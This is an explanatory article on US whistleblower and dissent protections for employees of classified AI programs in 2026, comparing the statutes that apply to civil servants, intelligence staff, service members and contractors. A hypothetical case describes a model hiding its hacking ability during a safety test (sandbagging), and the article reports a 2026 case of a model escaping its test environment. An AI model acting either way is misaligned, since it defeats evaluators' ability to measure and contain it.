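# Whistleblower protection and dissent channels for staff of classified AI programs

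## Why secrecy changes what an employee can do about an unsafe AI project

Whistleblower protection laws shield workers from punishment for reporting wrongdoing or danger. In the United States, Congress has passed many separate whistleblower statutes instead of a single federal law. Each covers particular workers, kinds of report and recipients. A report that meets a statute's conditions is called a protected disclosure, and punishing the worker for it, for example by firing them, is called retaliation.

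In a classified AI program, a government owns or directs a project to develop or run advanced AI, and the project's main details are secret by law. Someone who works in one and thinks it unsafe has few people to tell, and telling the wrong one can be a crime. Congress has written no whistleblower statute for such programs, so any account of that person's position has to apply general rules to a hypothetical case. Most of those rules are older than modern AI, and they fit these programs awkwardly.

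### The Right to Warn letter

The public argument about AI whistleblowers started in private companies. On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME counted eleven signers from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI.

The signers feared harms ranging from deeper inequality to the loss of control over AI systems. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They also objected that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, since many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

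The signers asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted staff to be able to raise concerns openly, as long as trade secrets were protected. Their most far-reaching request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They accepted that once a proper anonymous route existed, employees should try it first.

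Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that the company backed down after media coverage and that the law had offered little protection. It also describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI denied any connection and said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The paper argues that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will have noticed. It supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a May 2025 bill that would protect workers who report AI dangers as well as AI-related violations of law.

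A company could grant every request in the 2024 letter, because it owns its trade secrets and can release an employee from a contract. In a classified program, the secrets belong to the government, and a sympathetic manager has no general power to waive secrecy.

### Classification, clearances and compartments

To classify information is to formally designate it secret because its release could harm national security. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set out three levels: Confidential for information whose release officials expect would cause damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Under the order, officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, and anyone with lawful access can challenge a marking. But the information stays classified during the challenge, so a researcher who thinks a test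 result is wrongly classified cannot show it to outsiders while the challenge is pending.

A security clearance is the government's decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may have access to classified information. The holder signs a nondisclosure agreement that still applies after the job ends, and may see only the classified information they need for their work (the "need to know"). Classified work requires a clearance, so an agency that withdraws one can end a researcher's career in the field without formally dismissing them.

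Compartments further limit whom an employee can talk to. For an especially sensitive subject, officials restrict access to named people and brief each of them individually, which insiders call being "read in". Intelligence agencies do this with sensitive compartmented information, which is mostly about intelligence sources and methods. The Defense Department does it with special access programs, and even the existence of some of these is secret. Two researchers with Top Secret clearances can share an office and be unable to discuss their work. A worried employee may not know whether a colleague, or even an agency lawyer, has been briefed on the compartment, and a carelessly worded question could itself reveal secret information.

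### The audiences that secrecy removes

The signers of the 2024 letter wanted to be able to raise concerns with regulators, independent experts and, as a last resort, the public. Staff of a classified program cannot take their concerns to most of these groups.

The first option an employee loses to secrecy is going to the press, a considerable loss because press coverage is what made OpenAI act in Kokotajlo's case. An employee who gives a reporter classified details risks prosecution, even if the danger is real. Many intelligence employees must also submit their writing for government review before they publish it, even after they leave. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without this review, although the government did not contend in the case that the book contained classified information.

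An employee can in principle sue, but needs a lawyer, and the lawyer needs permission to hear the classified facts. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a lawsuit on national security grounds and sometimes ends the suit. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), involved a safety failure. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal to hand it over. The Air Force declassified the report decades later. It described maintenance failures, and the families said it contained no military secrets.

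Outside experts are harder to replace in AI than in most fields, because the methods for testing models are young and specialists often disagree about what a result means. The group of outsiders able to review such tests was already shrinking in 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defense of secret networks, works with other agencies on a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who objected that a developer can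 decline to hand over a model but cannot see or contest the benchmark behind the label.

That same month Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about press reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing unit, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) argues that open findings help other researchers and asks the administration to allow publication where possible. Secrecy does have a reasonable justification, since detailed tests of offensive hacking could guide attackers, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) concedes. But it also makes it harder for an employee inside the system to judge a worrying result, because there are fewer published results to compare it with and nobody outside can lawfully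 say whether the test was sound.

Congress is only a partial exception. Members need no clearance to see classified information, but in practice the sensitive material goes to particular committees. The two intelligence committees together have a few dozen of the 535 members. For some special access programs, the Secretary of Defense can waive ordinary reporting and inform only the chairs and senior minority members of the defense committees. Even members of the intelligence committees may have to ask for basic information by letter. On August 3, 2026, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to the administration about its new testing framework. Campus Technology reported that they asked which agencies would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part and what appeal developers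 would have. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

### Whistleblowing, dissent and leaking

If an employee writes a memo describing a safety problem in a classified program, the memo's legal status depends heavily on who receives it.

If the employee takes the memo to an authorized recipient, a person or body that may lawfully receive classified information in a report of this kind, the act is whistleblowing. The main authorized recipients are the intelligence committees and the inspectors general, who are officials inside government agencies who receive and investigate complaints. The law may then protect the employee if the memo's content and the employee's belief in it also meet the conditions.

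If the employee sends the memo up through the program's own management, as a disagreement with a decision, it is internal dissent. Some agencies have a dissent channel, a formal procedure for recording disagreement and getting a reasoned answer, and the dissenter need not allege any wrongdoing. In many disputes over AI safety, two competent people look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to use, and neither has broken a rule. Internal dissent usually gets no outside review, because the people who answer the memo belong to the organization that made the decision.

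An employee who gives the memo to a journalist, or to a friend at an AI laboratory who lacks the clearance, makes an unauthorized disclosure, commonly called a leak. Newspapers often call leakers whistleblowers, and some leakers have exposed serious abuses, but neither the employee's motive nor the memo's accuracy changes the legal category. The law on classified information has no counterpart to the last request in the 2024 letter, which was protection for people who go public after everything else has failed.

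### The government's role in frontier AI in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States has not publicly acknowledged any state-run frontier project, meaning one that trains a model to match or beat the best from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The public record cannot rule out a secret one. It does show that the government buys, tests, adapts and directs frontier AI, much of it on classified networks.

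The "Super Intelligence Force," which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is a task force meant to coordinate federal work on AI, not a development program, despite its name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor. The group answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

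The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which opened a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting produced a plan for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for AI laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar trouble. As Stan describes it, companies make the reports, so the system does little for an employee whose management disagrees that there is anything to report.

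The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which Trump set AI policy for the military and the intelligence agencies in June, is a better guide to what the government may do itself. By default, agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source technology, but they may customize AI or develop it internally where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Trump also called for a plan for high-security computing facilities built for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", and for a classified annex within 90 days. The policy therefore allows a state-run project but doesn't announce one. It also directs the Energy Department to work on national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, a research effort. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission across 278 projects, according to Stan's *White House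 steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026).

Running advanced AI in secret is already routine. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their models on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was not among them because it wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". Michael told reporters that by September the military had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

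The NSA was reportedly still using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally, to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all the models" but would not name the companies involved.

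The Pentagon has also discussed letting companies train special versions of their models on classified data. Company staff would need clearances to access it, according to The Decoder. If the plan goes ahead, some employees of private AI laboratories will work under the same secrecy as government staff. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off an AI system on which a mission depends, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. Under such terms, a company that came to share its employee's fears could still protest, but it could not simply withdraw the model.

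### A researcher with a bad test result

In a hypothetical case, a researcher with a Top Secret clearance tests models in a compartmented AI program before analysts use them. The newest model scores low on a test of hacking ability. The researcher suspects the score is misleading, removes clues that might show the model it is being tested, and runs the test again. The score rises sharply. The model had concealed abilities during a safety test, which AI researchers call sandbagging. The researcher reports this to the program's leaders, who read the report and order the model into use anyway.

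The case is invented, but evaluations of real models do go wrong. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told a government body. That employee would at least have worked for a company whose existence and products were public.

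In the invented case, nobody has stolen money or lied to Congress, and the model has not yet hurt anyone. The leaders may have a defensible position, because they need the model urgently and the second result might be an artifact of the altered test. The researcher can point to the June memorandum, in which Trump made it policy that national security AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and undergo rigorous testing. But the memorandum contains the usual clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government.

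Which law applies depends on who pays the researcher's salary, which could be an intelligence agency, the Defense Department, a contractor or the AI company that built the model.

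## Who is protected: how the employer determines which law applies

Suppose the program's leaders read the researcher's report, take the researcher off the project and then end the researcher's employment. Whether they broke the law, and who could provide a remedy, depends first on who the employer is. Congress wrote the relevant statutes at different times for different groups of workers, so half a dozen of them can apply within a single program that mixes civil servants, military officers, contractors and company engineers. No public cases show how courts would apply these statutes to classified AI programs.

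### Civil servants in the Defense and Energy Departments

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 usually covers civilians who work directly for the Defense Department or the Energy Department. Under its core provision, section 2302 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, managers may not punish an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes to be lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or a specific danger to the public. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that investigates such cases. The dispute can then go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which works much like a court for federal employment.

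The Act protects fewer disclosures when the information is classified. An employee may take classified facts to the Special Counsel, an inspector general, or someone the agency head has designated to receive them. But the Act protects a classified report to Congress only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and the report does not reveal intelligence sources and methods. The NSA is part of the intelligence community, but the Defense Department as a whole is not. A Defense Department employee who wants to tell Congress about a bad result on the NSA's classified hacking benchmark therefore can't rely on this clause, but could rely on it for a test that the Secretary of Defense had classified. Congress also added that nothing in the subsection authorizes punishing an employee who discloses information to Congress, and the employee's lawyer could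 cite that provision.

The Act's general protection covers reports to a supervisor, but not reports of information that an executive order requires to be kept secret. Read literally, this excludes a researcher who gives a classified test result to a cleared manager, unless the agency head has designated that manager to receive such reports. A court might read the condition more generously because the manager may lawfully see the result, but a careful employee would also send the report to the inspector general.

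### Who falls outside the Act

Congress excluded seven agencies by name: the FBI, the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs spy satellites) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The President can add any other agency or unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

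This list omits some of the intelligence community's 18 members. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history written for Congress, describes everyone in the community as excluded, but the statute's wording is narrower. For example, the Energy Department's intelligence office is part of the community, but its civil servants remain covered by the Whistleblower Protection Act unless the President has designated the office for exclusion.

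The President could easily designate a unit that builds models to sort intercepted messages, but would find it harder to describe one that trains general-purpose models for the whole military as an intelligence unit. The designation must come before the "personnel action" (the Act's term for a dismissal, transfer, poor evaluation or similar step), but it need not come before the employee's report. As written, the Act would let a President remove an employee's protection by designating the unit after the employee complained and before the dismissal.

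The Act also excludes individual positions that the government has taken out of the ordinary competitive hiring system because of their "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". The President can exclude other positions after finding that good administration requires it. Here again, the exclusion only has to come before the personnel action. The policy exclusion long mattered mostly for political appointees, but in 2026 the government began applying it to career staff.

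### The Schedule Policy/Career rule

President Trump created the new category in 2020 as Schedule F. President Biden abolished it in 2021, and Trump restored it on January 20, 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, published the final rule in February 2026. The rule leaves it to the President to move jobs into the category by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains.

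In early June, Trump removed civil service protections from close to 8,000 positions, according to *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026). *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026) reports that agencies had one week to carry out the change. The number is well below OPM's estimate of 50,000, but another order could raise it.

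Reclassified employees lose most of their rights to notice and appeal when an agency dismisses them, and they lose access to the Office of Special Counsel. Trump's order directs each agency to ban the same forms of retaliation through its own internal rules. OPM's *Policy Template* offers a model, though agencies may write different procedures. Under the template, the employee has 15 business days to complain to the agency's general counsel. An official in that office decides the case within 60 days, and the employee can't appeal. The agency head or general counsel may reopen a decision on their own initiative, so a manager's superiors can revisit a ruling in the employee's favor, but an employee who loses has no right to request reopening.

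Someone who only runs tests on AI models probably does not hold a policy post. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration reads the category broadly, to include people "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" draft guidance and other unpublished policy proposals. In a small AI program, the specialists who understand a model best are likely to help write the rules for testing and using it, which could put them in the new schedule.

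OPM argues that the people who shape policy should answer for results, and that under the old removal procedures they were very rarely held to account for poor performance or misconduct. The agency points out that Congress exempted policy-influencing jobs from those procedures in 1978. Hiring remains competitive, and the rule forbids loyalty tests, political patronage and use of the schedule for mass layoffs. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, says the rule preserves whistleblower protections.

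Critics reply that a protection does little if the accused agency enforces it. In *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, calls the remaining safeguards "merely symbolic." It reports that 94% of some 40,500 public comments opposed the rule, and wants Congress to let affected employees go straight to federal court and ask for a jury. POGO concedes that the old route was slow and costly, and believes that both the Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board have lost independence, so part of its complaint is that employees no longer have even a weak outside check.

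The two sides largely agree that the rule leaves retaliation formally forbidden but that no outside body enforces the ban any longer. For a classified program, the critics have the stronger argument, because so few outsiders could notice an unfair decision. The lawyer who judges the complaint works for the same agency head as the managers who ordered the model into use, and may first need those managers' help to get access to the compartment.

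The rule's legality is unsettled. The National Treasury Employees Union sued in Washington on the day Trump restored the schedule, and the court paused the case until the rule came out. In March 2026 the court agreed that the union could file a new complaint within 14 days of an order moving positions into the schedule, so the June order began that 14-day period. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and four unions have sued separately in Maryland.

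The Congressional Research Service describes a procedural obstacle for the challengers. Courts can strike down an agency's poorly reasoned decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, but precedent suggests that the President is not an "agency" under that law, and the rule leaves the final decision to the President. In the challengers' favor, a federal appeals court held in *NTEU v. Horner* (1988) that OPM could take jobs out of the competitive service only when this was necessary for good administration. Courts also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, though nobody knows yet whether that change applies to a President's reading of "policy-determining".

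In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan rejected the administration's claim that the Civil Service Reform Act usurps presidential power (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). The ruling weakens one basis for OPM's rule, which draws on a similar constitutional theory. But Furman's case did not concern the new schedule, and OPM also relies on the exemption that Congress wrote into the statute.

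### Intelligence agency employees

If the researcher works for the NSA or the CIA, the relevant law is section 3234 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. It covers the intelligence agencies, other than the FBI, that the Whistleblower Protection Act excludes by name, as well as any unit the President has designated.

As DeVine recounts, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA) gave intelligence staff a procedure for taking complaints to Congress but did not protect them from punishment. President Obama issued the first specific protections in a 2012 directive, and Congress put them into statute in 2014.

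On paper, an employee may report to supervisors in their own chain of command, other supervisors responsible for the subject, the agency head, the inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence and members of the congressional intelligence committees. On this point, an NSA researcher who reports a classified test result to a manager has stronger protection than a Defense Department civil servant who does the same.

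Enforcement is weaker. Congress left it to the President, instructing him to follow the procedures for ordinary civil servants as closely as possible. Under Obama's directive, the agency's inspector general investigates, and the employee can then ask a panel chaired by the intelligence community's inspector general for a review. The agency's inspector general and the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency head. The Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board have no role in enforcement.

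Section 3234 excludes policy-influencing posts in nearly the same words as the Whistleblower Protection Act. Under a further exception, which Congress enacted in 2014, the protections do not apply if an agency uses one of several special national security powers to dismiss the employee and its head notifies the intelligence committees within 30 days. An agency can therefore avoid the statute by its choice of legal basis for the dismissal, although the notice gives the committees a chance to ask questions.

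### The FBI

The FBI belongs to the intelligence community but has its own whistleblower law, section 2303 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. An FBI employee can report to supervisors, the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel, Congress and several internal disciplinary offices. The Attorney General writes the regulations against retaliation. In a 1997 memorandum, President Clinton barred the Justice Department from delegating enforcement to the FBI.

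Since December 2022, FBI employees who lose a retaliation complaint have been able to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and those who have waited 180 days without a final decision can go to the Board directly. If an FBI analyst and an NSA analyst both faced retaliation for reporting the same concern about the same model, only the FBI analyst could take the case to a board outside the intelligence agencies. Here too, the law excludes policy-influencing posts.

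The FBI's contractors have less protection. A 2018 provision protects their reports to supervisors, the inspector general, the Special Counsel and the internal offices, but not to Congress. Only FBI employees can appeal to the board.

### Service members

A military officer assigned to the program comes under the Military Whistleblower Protection Act (10 U.S.C. § 1034). It protects communications with members of Congress, inspectors general and the chain of command, among others. The inspector general of the Defense Department or of the officer's service investigates retaliation, and a board for the correction of military records can correct the officer's record to undo harm to their career.

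The section applies even when the officer works inside an intelligence agency. But as DeVine observes, it has no procedure for protecting classified material in a report, and the ICWPA, which does have one, does not mention the armed forces. An officer who wants to tell a member of Congress about a secret AI test must work out how to do so lawfully, and the section does not protect unlawful communications.

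Some people may have two sets of rights. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including OpenAI's product chief at the time. If one of them raised a concern about a military AI system, section 1034 would cover punishment by the Army but not a pay cut by the company.

### Contractors and the national laboratories

Contractors do much of the government's AI work and run most Energy Department laboratories. A researcher at Los Alamos or Lawrence Livermore may hold a clearance and work on a government site for an entire career but be paid by the organization that manages the laboratory.

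Two nearly identical statutes cover ordinary contractors. Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code applies to companies working for the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 applies to those working for civilian agencies such as the Energy Department. The employee complains to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to report, and the agency head then has 30 days to decide. An employee who loses, or who has waited 210 days without an order, can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. Employees have three years to file the first complaint, compared with 15 business days for a reclassified civil servant under OPM's template.

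In this respect an ordinary contractor's employee has more protection than most government staff, but Congress withdrew much of it for intelligence work. Neither statute applies to an element of the intelligence community. The statutes also do not protect a report by an intelligence contractor's employee if the report relates to an intelligence element's activities, or if the employee discovered the problem while providing services to one. The Defense Department's acquisition rules repeat the exception in *Scope of subpart*.

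An employee's protection can depend on the contract as well as the employer. A company might test models for the Army under one contract and for the NSA under another. Section 4701 protects an employee who finds a danger in an Army logistics system unrelated to intelligence, but it does not apply if the same employee finds a danger while working on the NSA contract.

Section 3234, the intelligence employees' law, then applies. Congress extended it to contractors in January 2018, more than four years after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked secret documents and claimed that the official channels did not protect people in his position. Contractors' employees can report to the same officials as agency staff can, and also to their own company's managers. As with agency staff, the statute leaves enforcement procedures to the President and does not let these employees take a claim to a jury.

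The exceptions in the ordinary contractor statutes cover all 18 members of the intelligence community, but Section 3234 covers only contractors for the six agencies it names and for units the President has designated. Someone who works under contract for Army intelligence or the Energy Department's intelligence office therefore appears to lose the protection of the ordinary statutes without gaining that of Section 3234, unless the President has designated that unit.

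Laboratory staff may also be able to use the Energy Department's own contractor employee protection program, established under 10 CFR part 708. The department's Office of Hearings and Appeals decides the cases. The intelligence exception in section 4712 limits only that section, so it does not by itself exclude laboratory employees from the department's program. It is unclear how a complaint based on compartmented facts would fare there. It is also unclear whether a laboratory that does a project for the NSA under its Energy Department contract becomes an intelligence contractor.

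Contractors' employees are also vulnerable when a government official wants them removed and asks the company to act. All three statutes forbid a company to retaliate at an official's request, unless the request is an order that the official has the authority to give and that leaves the company no choice. An order from a program manager who has the power to remove people from a contract might fall under this exception.

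A pending Senate bill, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (S. 874), would change much of this. Its sponsors are Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican. The version that came out of committee in December 2025 would delete the intelligence exceptions from both ordinary contractor statutes, opening the inspector general and jury route to people on intelligence contracts. It would also protect workers who refuse an illegal order, stop companies from using arbitration agreements to keep these cases out of court, and make clear that no official has the authority to request a reprisal. The Senate passed the bill on April 29, 2026, but the House still has to pass it.

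S. 874 would keep the existing sentence in section 4712 stating that the section does not authorize anyone to disclose classified information, so the bill would not create a new right to do so.

### Staff of AI companies

In the simplest case, an AI company's engineer who joins a classified program is a contractor's employee. Section 4701 applies if the company has a Defense Department contract to adapt its model for military planning, and section 3234 applies if the customer is the NSA.

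The form of the agreement can make coverage uncertain. Section 4701 covers contracts and grants, and defines a contractor as someone awarded a contract by an agency it covers. The Pentagon often buys new technology through "other transactions", which Congress deliberately distinguished from contracts and grants so that the military could avoid much of procurement law. In 2025 it used one for a prototype deal with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. It is uncertain whether an engineer working under such an agreement counts as a contractor's employee, and S. 874 does not mention other transactions in its definition of the people it protects.

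Some companies will have no agreement of either kind. A developer might give the government a model for classified testing, and one of its cleared employees might learn from the results that the model is more dangerous than the company admits. None of the contractor statutes covers a company that has no contract or grant. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to protect employees like this one, but it is still a bill, and its fit with classified work is a separate problem.

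Companies also lend people to the government. If an agency formally appoints a company engineer, even for a few months, the engineer becomes a federal employee for that period and has the rights that come with the agency and the post. An engineer who works alongside agency staff but stays on the company's payroll does not become a federal employee or gain those rights.

### What the choice of agency decides

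The agency that runs a classified AI program thus determines much of what its staff can do about retaliation. Suppose a team of contractors tests models at an Energy Department laboratory, on a project with no intelligence customer. They can complain to an inspector general and eventually take their case to a jury. If the government transfers the project to the NSA because it has better secure computers, they lose the right to a jury trial, even if they do the same work in the same place. If the Energy Department instead hires them as civil servants, they gain access to the Office of Special Counsel, but could lose it if a President moves their jobs into Schedule Policy/Career.

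Officials need not intend this. They will probably choose which agency runs a program based on security, budget and expertise, without considering employment law. Some of the most sensitive testing is already done at the NSA, whose staff have no access to the Special Counsel or the board.

Before sending a memo, the researcher therefore needs to know which agency awarded the contract, whether the President has designated the unit, and who classified the test result. In a compartmented program, some of those facts may be secret, and the person best placed to explain them may be the manager whose decision is in dispute.

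| Employer | Main law | Who handles a retaliation complaint | Main limit on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense or Energy Department (civil servant) | Whistleblower Protection Act, 5 U.S.C. 2302 | Office of Special Counsel, then Merit Systems Protection Board | Excludes designated intelligence units and policy-influencing posts |
| Same departments, post in Schedule Policy/Career | The agency's own policy | Agency general counsel, under OPM's template | No outside review under the template |
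| NSA, CIA or another covered intelligence agency | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Agency inspector general, then possibly a review panel | Excludes policy-influencing posts and certain national security dismissals |
| FBI | 5 U.S.C. 2303 | Justice Department, then Merit Systems Protection Board | Excludes policy-influencing posts |
| Armed forces | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Military inspectors general and records correction boards | No procedure for classified reports |
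| Defense contractor | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Inspector general, agency head, then federal court | Excludes intelligence work |
| Energy Department contractor, including most national laboratories | 41 U.S.C. 4712; 10 CFR 708 | Inspector general, agency head, then federal court; or the Office of Hearings and Appeals | Section 4712 excludes intelligence work |
| Contractor for a covered intelligence agency | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Procedures set by the President | No route to a jury |
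| AI company with a federal contract | The contractor law for the agency concerned | As for that agency's other contractors | Unclear for "other transactions" |
| AI company with no federal contract or grant | None of these laws | None of these bodies | The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill |

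## What counts as a reportable safety concern

Even a researcher whose job the law covers has no protection for a memo about a concern the law doesn't list. Congress listed the kinds of concern an employee may report, and the lists differ by statute. Courts and administrative boards interpreted the terms in disputes over park police, body armor and nuclear transport, so the judgments below about AI cases are arguments from analogy.

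### The categories and their wording

The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) lists what most civil servants may report: violations of laws, rules or regulations; gross mismanagement or waste; abuses of authority; and any "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

Some of these terms are narrower than they sound. The Federal Circuit, which issued most of the important rulings, held in *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004) that a lawful policy is gross mismanagement only if reasonable people could not debate that it is wrong. That makes the category almost useless for AI safety, where qualified people debate nearly every important decision. The Merit Systems Protection Board defines an abuse of authority as an arbitrary use of power that harms someone's rights or brings personal gain to the official or people the official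 favors. A manager who threatens a tester's job to get a score changed might meet that definition, but one who merely overrules the tester does not.

Intelligence employees have a slightly different list in section 3234. Under the ICWPA, they may also take problems that qualify as an "urgent concern" to Congress.

| Subject of the report | Whistleblower Protection Act | Section 3234 (agency staff) | ICWPA urgent concern |
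|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rules | Any law, rule or regulation | Any federal law, rule or regulation | Serious or flagrant violation of law or executive order |
| Bad management | Gross mismanagement | Mismanagement | Serious or flagrant problem or deficiency |
| Misuse of power | Abuse of authority | Abuse of authority | Serious or flagrant abuse |
| Danger to the public | Substantial and specific danger | Substantial and specific danger | No separate category |
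| Misleading Congress | No separate category | No separate category | False statement or willful withholding |
| Policy disagreement | Excluded, unless the employee reasonably believes it reveals misconduct or danger | No exclusion in the text | Excluded, with no exception |

Section 3234 requires only "mismanagement", so on paper an NSA employee can report a less extreme failure than a Defense Department civil servant can. President Obama's 2012 directive had required "gross mismanagement", as DeVine records. Under the ordinary contractor laws, most reportable concerns must relate to the contract, but a contractor's employee can report a substantial and specific danger even if it is unrelated.

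An intelligence employee who wants to reach Congress has to consider two of these lists, because the ICWPA governs the procedure and section 3234 governs the protection. *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, a web page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, mixes the two. It defines urgent concerns using the civil service list, which includes gross mismanagement and substantial and specific danger. The ICWPA defines them differently, so an employee who drafts a complaint from the web page could leave out what the statute requires.

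### Reasonable belief

An employee's concern can qualify even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out. Congress wrote this test, which came from the Federal Circuit, into the Whistleblower Protection Act in 2012. The employee's motive does not matter. The same court held in *Reid v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2007) that a reasonable belief in an imminent violation is enough, so the researcher can report before the model goes into use.

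Secrecy can make it easier for an employee to show that a belief was reasonable. Suppose a researcher believes a model is dangerous, but engineers in another compartment have built a safeguard that cuts it off from outside networks. The researcher has no lawful way to learn of the safeguard and so could not readily find out about it, which means the belief is still reasonable. It might not be if the researcher had ignored a test log on their own system.

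Section 3033 of title 50 has a less demanding standard than the ordinary reasonable-belief test. It prohibits reprisals against an intelligence employee for complaining to the intelligence community's inspector general about a danger, mismanagement or a violation, unless the employee knew the complaint was false or willfully disregarded whether it was true. It would therefore protect an employee whose alarm was honest but unreasonable.

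### When a danger is substantial and specific

In the leading case, Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a *Washington Post* reporter in 2003 that her force had too few officers to protect the public. The Interior Department dismissed her in July 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled against her, finding that she had voiced a policy disagreement on which reasonable people might differ.

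The Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). Judge Prost wrote that the Board had wrongly applied the test for gross mismanagement to a warning of danger. Prost conceded that any decision about a police budget trades some risks against others and could be said to endanger someone. But Congress had listed danger separately from gross mismanagement, so an employee who objects to a policy may also be disclosing a danger that results from it.

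Prost then named three factors that decide whether a danger qualifies. The first is how likely the harm is. A harm that could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not count. The second is how soon the harm may occur, and near harms count for much more than distant ones. These two factors help determine whether the danger is specific. The third is the nature of the harm, meaning its potential consequences. This factor helps determine whether the danger is substantial.

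The case returned to the court two years later. Judge Dyk's opinion in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) applies the factors to Chambers's remark that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the law protected this remark because she had named a serious harm that had already happened and had given its cause. Her expertise in public safety helped show that her belief was reasonable. The court refused to protect her remark that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because a budget figure alone reveals no danger. The Board ordered her reinstatement in January 2011, six and a half years after her dismissal.

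Chambers could talk to a newspaper because no law or executive order required her information to be kept secret. For a classified program, the case is therefore a guide only to what concerns staff can report, not to whom they can report them.

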